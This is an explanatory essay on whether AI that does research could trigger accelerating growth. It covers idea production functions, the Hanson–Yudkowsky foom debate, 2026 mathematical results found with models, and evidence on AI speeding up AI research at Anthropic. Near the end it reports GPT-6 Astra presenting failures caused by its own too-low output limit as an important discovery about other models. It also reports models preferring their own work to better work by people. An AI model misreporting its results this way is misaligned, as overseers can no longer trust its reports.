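If effort rises in proportion to A, we can replace L with A in the first step, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. With λ at 1 and β at 3, every doubling of A would cut the growth rate to a quarter, even though effort would double too.

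The feedback in Kremer's farming societies was much stronger, because population rose with the cube of technology. The growth rate is proportional to A^(3λ − β), so with λ at 1 it accelerates as long as β is below 3. If land's share is smaller than Kremer's generous estimate, the limit on β is higher, reaching 10 at a share of one tenth. Ideas could therefore have become much harder to find in the past while the pace of change still increased, because each improvement supported so many more inventors. But Garfinkel warns that estimating a key number in Kremer's model from more recent data may remove the acceleration.

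In modern rich countries this feedback has largely stopped, because higher incomes no longer lead to larger families. These countries have increased research effort mainly by spending more on it.

### Falling research productivity

Research effort has increased enormously over the last century, which makes the period a good test of whether more effort alone is enough to speed up change. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and they found it falling sharply almost everywhere they looked. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

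The 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending across the whole American economy by the earnings of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Meanwhile, productivity growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity, the amount of growth per unit of research effort, fell 41-fold. It halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

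The paper gives similar figures for individual technologies. For each crop, the ranges come from two versions of the calculation.

| | Years | Research productivity (% change a year) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 to −4.4 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
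| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 | −0.9 to 2.5 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have a far smaller β. This is possible because β measures how much harder research becomes for a given amount of progress, and chips progressed quickly. Their density grew by about 35 per cent a year, so researchers soon used up the easier improvements, although each step made the next only slightly harder. The corn results are more discouraging, because breeders had a proven method of invention and steadily increased their efforts, but yields didn't rise any faster.

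The word "productivity" can mislead here because Bloom and colleagues define it in terms of percentage growth. Suppose a team of breeders adds one bushel an acre every year. That is a 2 per cent gain when a field yields 50 bushels an acre, but only 1 per cent when it yields 100. By this definition the team has become half as productive, although it still adds the same amount of corn each year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

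They also mention other possible causes. Established firms may do more research just to protect their position, and cuts in basic research may have made applied research less effective. The decline could then be real even if ideas aren't running out.

### The argument from patents

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this method infers ideas from growth without observing them directly, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weak competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. The method also sets β separately for each industry and period, at whatever value makes the equation fit.

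They instead linked patents to the records of all private American firms with employees, covering 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose, as did breakthrough patents per dollar, which Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts at three times the 1977 level. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, suggesting that other inventors built on it. Within a firm, 10 per cent more research spending went with about 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady.

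This is strong evidence against the idea that American researchers are running out of ideas, but the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues compare growth in a firm's productivity with percentage growth in its stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones to increase its stock by 10 per cent, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100. If each researcher produced the same number of ideas every year (β = 1), Fort and colleagues would find no decline in patents per researcher, but Bloom and colleagues would still find falling research productivity. A rising number of patents per researcher suggests that β is less than 1, well below 3.4, but steady growth would still require more and more researchers unless β was 0.

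Patents also cover only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the results depend on the measure used. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, point out that publications per researcher have risen sharply while measures of novelty have not. They add that the alternatives to Bloom and colleagues' explanation have also drawn criticism.

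Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that firms spent more on research, though they should have noticed and cut back if it was becoming 8 to 10 per cent less productive every year. Among American manufacturers, they found that the return on an extra dollar of research doubled from 1976 to 2018. They conclude that innovations also become obsolete sooner because rivals replace them. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, soon had more than 18 rivals, and Lotus took over its market after 1983. When one firm displaces another, part of its gain is the other's loss, so research can pay individual firms well without doing as much for the whole economy.

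Whichever explanation is right, more research has not been enough to speed up growth. In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. If discoveries have become harder to make, supporters of the method version of the claim can easily explain this. If discoveries have not become harder, something must be stopping new ideas from having their usual effect.

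Asterisk suggests that the obstacle lies in markets. Breeders might produce better seed every year, for example, but yields would stagnate if farmers didn't hear about it or thought it too risky to try. The magazine cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which the productivity of individual American firms grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. If this is the main cause, the recent slowdown is a failure of diffusion, which would fit Hanson's view better than a shortage of inventors or ideas. Market power, regulation and poor access to finance could each help explain why more productive firms stopped winning customers, but economists have not established the cause.

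## How the argument is carried over to machines that do research

In Kremer's model, better technology supported more people, who produced more inventions. Machines that do research could restart this loop, which has largely stopped in rich countries, since raising and training a researcher takes more than twenty years and copying a program takes minutes. The argument for very fast change runs roughly as follows:

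1. Growth in the capacity to invent set the pace of past change.
2. Machines can have that capacity.
3. Machines' capacity can grow faster than people's, because software is easy to copy and the machines can help to improve it.
4. Nothing else will hold change back for long.
5. So change will speed up sharply.

Even if research effort grows with technology again, growth won't necessarily accelerate. Suppose that doubling the stock of ideas multiplies research effort by 2^s. In the idea production function, growth then speeds up only if s × λ is greater than β, where λ adjusts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. In Kremer's farming societies, s was 3. With λ at 1 and the values of β that Bloom and colleagues estimated, s would have to be more than 3 for growth to accelerate across the whole American economy, but only above about 0.2 for computer chips. The argument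 is therefore much more plausible for some fields than for the economy as a whole.

### Good's last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*), provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it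 under control.

Good assumes in his definition that machines can invent, so he argues only that they would keep improving each other, which requires no claim about the past. But each redesign has to make another worthwhile one possible, which the definition doesn't guarantee. If the first redesign made a machine 10 per cent better and the gain halved each time, the machines would level off about 21 per cent above where they started.

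### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence that the gains wouldn't shrink so quickly. He and Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon surpasses everyone else.

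Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can have enormous effects, and he sees no reason why changes should stop having such effects just above the human level.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, and he sees no sign that each improvement to the brain took far longer than the one before. He also notes that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had quickly stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, freeing energy for other things, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so he infers that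 better ways of thinking made a large brain more useful.

Natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as the brains improved, but an AI that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning. Yudkowsky compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 more on average, activity falls to about 55 per cent of its original level after a thousand rounds. At 1.0006, the reactor's actual figure, it rises by about 82 per cent over the same number of rounds and keeps rising. Self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Yudkowsky admits the comparison is inexact, because an AI would have to think of a new improvement every time, whereas uranium atoms keep splitting.

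The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky himself notes that selection pressure for intelligence was probably increasing during this period. If so, progress could have stayed steady even as improvements got harder to find. Shared know-how is an obvious possible cause of this increase, since a large brain is more useful when there is more to learn from other people.

### Was it the brain or the culture?

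Hanson thinks people's main advantage over chimpanzees was their ability to accumulate insights through culture. Language made their culture more precise, while free hands and wide travels gave them more uses for it. He also thinks culture brings only small benefits until a species can support enough of it. If crossing that threshold explains most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, the gap is a poor guide to what a better mind could do. An AI trained on human writing has the accumulated knowledge from the start and can't get the same boost again.

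Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously in the 2013 report, but answers that if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so culture alone can't produce that kind of understanding. He also doubts that people have gained all they can from sharing. AIs might be able to transfer whole skills, like thousands of Einsteins reading each other's minds. But he concedes that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1 per cent of what each mind works out could matter far more than going from 1 to 99 per cent.

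We can learn more by holding one of the two causes fixed. On Hanson's figures, annual growth rose nearly 70-fold between the farming and industrial eras. Better brains can't explain that rise, because as far as anyone knows, human brains have changed little since farming began. Conversely, chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs and some uses of tools, but far less than a human child learns in the same surroundings. So the human case is good evidence that a mind has to reach a certain level before it can take part in cumulative culture, but much weaker evidence that minds further above that level would speed up change in proportion.

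### Could one machine pull ahead?

Hanson agrees that machines could greatly speed up change, and expects another jump in growth like those that came with farming and industry. But he rejects a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with a tiny share of the world's resources, find a big innovation in software design and race ahead (Hanson's description is quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In 2008 Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

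Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Few groups have been better placed to speed up their own work with their own inventions, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

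Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance, making it 50 per cent better makes the team only 2.5 per cent better. If it accounts for half, the team gains 25 per cent, which is much more likely to lead to another improvement. Engelbart could help people move sentences around a screen, but he couldn't improve the thinking behind them. This explains the failure well. By the same reasoning, an AI system that writes all of a laboratory's code may still change little if most of the laboratory's time goes on something else.

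Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether rivals could copy a leader. Chimpanzees had no way to copy a better brain, so our ancestors kept the whole advantage. But Hanson cites estimates that incoming farmers accounted for only 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in places such as Europe and Bali, because the people already there learned to farm. Industry gave its pioneers a smaller lead still, and he expects the trend to continue. Yudkowsky expected AI to reverse it, because AIs with different designs would struggle to use each other's skills. He pointed out in 2008 that nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program.

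That part of his case now looks weak. Developers routinely take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to a new purpose. Hanson was also largely right that AI would advance mainly through more knowledge and computing power, with new designs playing a smaller part. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes the past decade as an era of scaling up existing approaches with more data and computing power. But Yudkowsky was right about generality. He doubted that programmers could build an AI that could do biology research but couldn't learn many other jobs, and today's leading models are general.

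### AI as a method of invention

Cockburn and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2018, that machines can contribute to invention, and they didn't assume that the machines would redesign themselves. In their view, AI could be both a method of invention, as hybrid breeding was, and a general-purpose technology. Economists use "general-purpose technology" for something like the electric motor, which spreads through many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Such a method could change research in many fields at once, and each field's progress would give developers another reason to improve the AI.

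They were considering only deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples. They left out robots because these mostly replaced labour in production, and symbolic systems, which follow rules that programmers write down, because research on them seemed to have stalled. Their main example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict how candidate drug molecules would behave in the body, so that chemists could test the most promising ones first. No drug found in this way had reached the market when they wrote.

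Cockburn and colleagues counted papers and patents on AI from 1990 to 2015 to see whether researchers were taking up the method. Papers on learning systems shifted sharply towards applications after 2009. Research on learning systems had grown slowly but steadily outside the United States. American researchers were less committed to it before 2009 and have been catching up since. The shift towards applications shows that the method was spreading, but it doesn't show that people who used it invented more.

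They expected access to data to be the main obstacle. The company with the largest collection of examples can train the best system, which gives it a reason to keep the examples to itself. Other researchers then have less to learn from, so competition to use a method of invention could make the method less productive. They suggested policies to encourage companies and public bodies to share important data.

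### Three forecasts

If individual minds matter most, a better model is worth more than any number of copies of a weaker one. Yudkowsky mentions Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess match against "the World", in which Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The match slightly overstates the advantage of a lone genius, because the World had to agree on one move at a time, whereas inventors can try thousands of things and keep whatever works.

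The speed of a single mind would matter too, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet aeroplane before someone had worked out how to burn fuel in an engine. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks in a row. An ordinary processor gets through about a hundred times as many steps in a day. Each step is far simpler than a remark, but a computer could still fit a very large number of dependent steps into a week. Adding more copies of a mind can't replace this speed, and the copies may duplicate each other's work.

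If populations matter most, the number of copies of a program, their variety and the way they share results become decisive. Programs are copied without errors, so in Henrich's copying model both the copying loss, a, and the spread, b, are zero, and skill never changes, even with a billion copies. For skill to improve, the copies have to try different things, either because they get different tasks or because their developers build in some randomness. Even then, the gain grows slowly with the number of copies, N, because it depends on b × ln N, which only doubles when N rises from a thousand to a million.

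Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend this version in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the idea of a single giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and expect progress to come from well-designed societies of people and AIs. As evidence, they cite findings that advanced models reason more accurately by simulating exchanges among several agents. This fits the individual version equally well, because a single model that can simulate a debate may not need the rest of the society.

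*What AI needs to accelerate the way humans innovate*, an anthropologist's essay in Fast Company Middle East, also credits technological progress to collaboration, and warns that language models tend to give common answers, which could reduce the variety that collaboration needs. But one of its examples counts against the claim that progress comes from collaboration. Expert play in the board game Go hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, although thousands of strong players were learning from each other. Then DeepMind's program AlphaGo came up with new strategies, and human masters adopted them. In that case a better mind found improvements that the population had not, though Go gives instant and unambiguous results, which most research doesn't.

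If methods and institutions matter most, laboratories, testing and adoption set the pace of progress. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. A machine that discovered it instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI and several start-ups are working on AI that improves itself, but that companies would still have to reorganise their work and workers would have to decide when to trust the systems. Frey draws a similar lesson from the 1990s. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said he found it astounding that personal computers and the internet had produced only about a decade of faster productivity growth, mostly in the United States. This is also a difficulty for the population version of the argument, because those technologies had connected the world's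 best scientists and inventors.

### Frey's case against the last invention

In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* (2026), Frey grants for the sake of argument that machines will find genuinely new solutions, but he argues that other things would still hold change back. He describes discovery as a chain only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines, but it broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, a machine might find a cure that nobody can test, manufacture or get approved.

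Frey's best point is about know-how that nobody has written down. Henry Ford's great achievement was a way of organising production as well as a car. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited his factories because the knowledge they needed was in the order of the work, the tooling and the workers' habit of solving problems as they arose, and no blueprint contained it. Toyota's rivals later had similar trouble copying its production system. Frey adds that if such knowledge spread easily, whole industries wouldn't cluster in places like Silicon Valley.

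Frey raises three objections to recording everything workers do with cameras and sensors. Workers may not share what they know while someone is watching them, European privacy law would get in the way, and some judgment can't be recorded at all. These are real problems for anyone who wants to copy existing know-how, but a machine might not need to copy it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* describes how economists once sharply separated routine tasks, whose rules people can explain, from tasks that depend on knowledge they can't put into words, and expected machines to manage only the routine ones. The essay calls this kind of division misguided, and AlphaGo shows why, since it found strong moves that no expert could have explained to it. A machine that ran a factory could develop its own habits through practice, as Ford's workers did, without filming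 anyone.

Practice takes time, though. AlphaGo could play millions of games inside a computer, but a machine learning to run a production line would have to wait for real metal to cool and real parts to break. The need for unwritten know-how is therefore a better reason to expect a delay than a permanent limit on what machines can do.

Frey also argues that people would remain useful as partners, because an AI would have to beat people who were also using AI. He points out that in 2023, years after AlphaGo's victory, an amateur reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. But researchers had used another program to find that weakness, so it isn't a good example of human insight making up for a machine's weaknesses. A person whose blind spots differ from the machine's also helps only if they can tell when the machine is wrong. If a machine makes 10 mistakes in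 1,000 decisions, a supervisor who corrects half of them but also overrules 2 per cent of the good decisions leaves about 25 mistakes.

Some of Frey's examples do not count against Good's claim. Good said that people would not need to make any more inventions, which could be true even if the machines' inventions took decades to spread. A cure waiting for approval has already been invented, even if it is not yet an innovation. Ford's factory is a better counterexample, because working out how to organise production was part of the inventing.

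A slow stage also limits the rate of change less if many projects can go through it at once. In the drug example, each drug still spends seven years in testing, but a hundred could be tested at the same time. The first would arrive only three years earlier, but after that new drugs could arrive far more often than they do now. Testing that many would require many more clinics, patients and inspectors, which can't be copied like a program.

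## What automated research had shown by late 2026

Machines that can invent ought to show it first in mathematics, where testing an idea doesn't require patients or factories. They did so in 2026, when three results settled questions that experts had failed to answer. These results also show how people and machines divided the work.

### Three problems that people had posed

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does quite well. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1. It also has 12 at distance 5, because a point 3 across and 4 up is as far away as a point 5 across. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size therefore gives it 12 points at distance 1 instead of four, and larger grids can be scaled to do even better. Erdős conjectured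 that no arrangement could do much better than these scaled grids as n grows. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture in May, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture, posed by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Suppose the formulas stretch or shrink every tiny region by the same factor and never flatten one. Then anyone who knows roughly which list produced a result can work out exactly which list it was. Keller conjectured that the result alone would be enough. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for lists of three or more numbers, because two different lists can give the same result. The mathematician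 Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. They had made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, this saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, so it won't make any real program faster. But researchers had relied on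 these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work as they stand. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

These results are inventions by any reasonable definition, and they show that machines can do more than repeat what people already know. But people had posed all three problems, and each had a definite answer that experts could check. The models never had to notice a problem worth solving, the way Jens Reimer did when his kayak veered off course. A proof looks the same whether a model found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth, so we can't tell from these results whether better minds or more attempts made the difference. None of the results made AI itself better, which the argument for an intelligence explosion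 requires.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), applies the idea production function to AI research. They look for the conditions under which progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing power stayed fixed. In their model, Good's intelligence explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because improvements could become harder to find or some other input could run short.

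In place of a general stock of ideas, they use algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each of these links has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if their product is greater than 1:

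return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

If the product is exactly 1, a small improvement in algorithms leads to another of the same size. If it is less than 1, each improvement is smaller than the one before, as in Fermi's reactor below its threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. One unit is a small step, the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. But a single score can hide differences between skills. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was three units ahead of Astra.

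Their estimate is easiest to follow over one year:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Effort has to triple again for efficiency to triple again.
2. Data on past models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 units of ECI. (The estimated elasticity is 6.5, and 6.5 × ln 3 is 7.1.)
3. For AI to keep this going without outside help, those 7 units would have to triple research effort by themselves. That takes a gain of about 15 per cent per unit, since 1 / 6.5 is 0.154.

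They then compare this threshold with progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9 per cent per unit. By this estimate, acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger.

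### How firm is the 9 per cent?

The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If the true gain was twofold, each unit added only about 4 per cent. Engineers' productivity is only part of research productivity, since experiments need computing power as well as code.

But an average over 16 units could also hide a recent rise. If the first ten units made engineers only 50 per cent more productive and the last six accounted for the rest of a fourfold gain, each of those six would have added about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

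The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with that rate if the rest of their calculation stays the same.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
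| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per unit would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. So the calculation is a good guide to what companies should measure, but it can't reliably show which side of the threshold they are on.

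### Bottlenecks and narrow acceleration

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several inputs that could run short:

- **People.** If AI agents write good code but have poor judgement about what to try, adding more agents helps less and less until a person decides what they should do.
- **Computing power.** In 2024, by one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. Some improvements in algorithms also pay off fully only in larger training runs.
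- **Data.** Some researchers think that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering out bad training text may help only once, though AI systems could perhaps design new training exercises for their successors.

Automating part of the work can produce a spurt of progress that soon fades. Suppose training a model takes 100 days, split equally between two kinds of calculation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training takes 55 days. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, training still takes 50.5 days, because the other half still takes 50 days.

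Higher revenue could relieve some of these shortages, because companies that sell better models can buy more chips and data. But that takes longer than improving a program, and local people may object to new data centres. Such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration. AI research depends heavily on coding and on making programs run faster, and a computer can quickly check whether a change to a program has worked. Models could therefore keep getting better at improving models while progressing much more slowly at other work, such as running a hospital. Narrow acceleration might solve old mathematical puzzles long before it had much effect on economic growth. The results of 2026 fit that description, though progress in mathematics and coding could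 still spread to other kinds of work.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude was writing much of it, while the engineers gave directions and reviewed the results. The company said the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

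Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks the figure still implies a large gain. Using several standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. Some of his colleagues disagree with this conclusion. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as older code and no wordier. That is a strong assumption, because an agent that takes 200 lines to do what a careful programmer would do in 50 would quadruple the line count without getting more done.

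METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about the fourfold figure, including what people were asked and how long they spent answering. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even these gains may be overstated, since a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

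### METR's assessment of the pace

A better approach is to ask how fast the models themselves have been improving. METR staff studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

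That conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

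Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human research is another possible cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, in the middle of the acceleration, so at least one of the largest steps may have owed little to AI.

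Readers can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, which is weaker evidence than published data but stronger than Anthropic's word alone. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

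The estimate might also be hard to repeat. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores can't rise much further, even if the models improve. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were approaching this point. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

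### Twice as fast, or faster and faster?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. The company told investors in a filing that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

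Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled rate of progress doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a gain of 9 per cent per unit makes the strength of the feedback loop about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5, with a return to research of 1). Each improvement then leads to another about 60 per cent as large, and so on. If outside research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, the feedback eventually makes algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast as without it (1 / (1 − 0.6)). Progress could therefore double in speed and later settle at a steady rate. If the loop's strength were above 1, progress would keep getting faster, but the two cases could look much the same after a year.

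### Original ideas and first attempts

Whether the loop gets stronger depends on which parts of research the models can take over. At the end of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Technical primer* that agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI describes recursive self-improvement as the stage at which the whole process needs no human intervention, and by that definition it had not begun.

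Epoch AI tested how well models do the messier parts of research by giving them its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. By that standard, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they submitted. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

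In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was evaluating other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A person following Baron-Cohen's if-and-then loop would have raised the limit, kept everything else the same and run the test again. Astra could have done this check but didn't recognise that the result needed one.

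The next round had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

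Reusing ideas is a fairly minor weakness in the models. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that most human inventions recombine existing ideas, and many published papers do little more. Relying on first attempts is more serious, because it cuts out the trials that turn a mediocre idea into a good one. The models' preference for their own work makes this worse, since a model that can't tell which version is better won't improve by making more. If every agent in a population preferred its own work, none would copy the best performer, so the population would lose the benefit of large numbers in Henrich's copying model.

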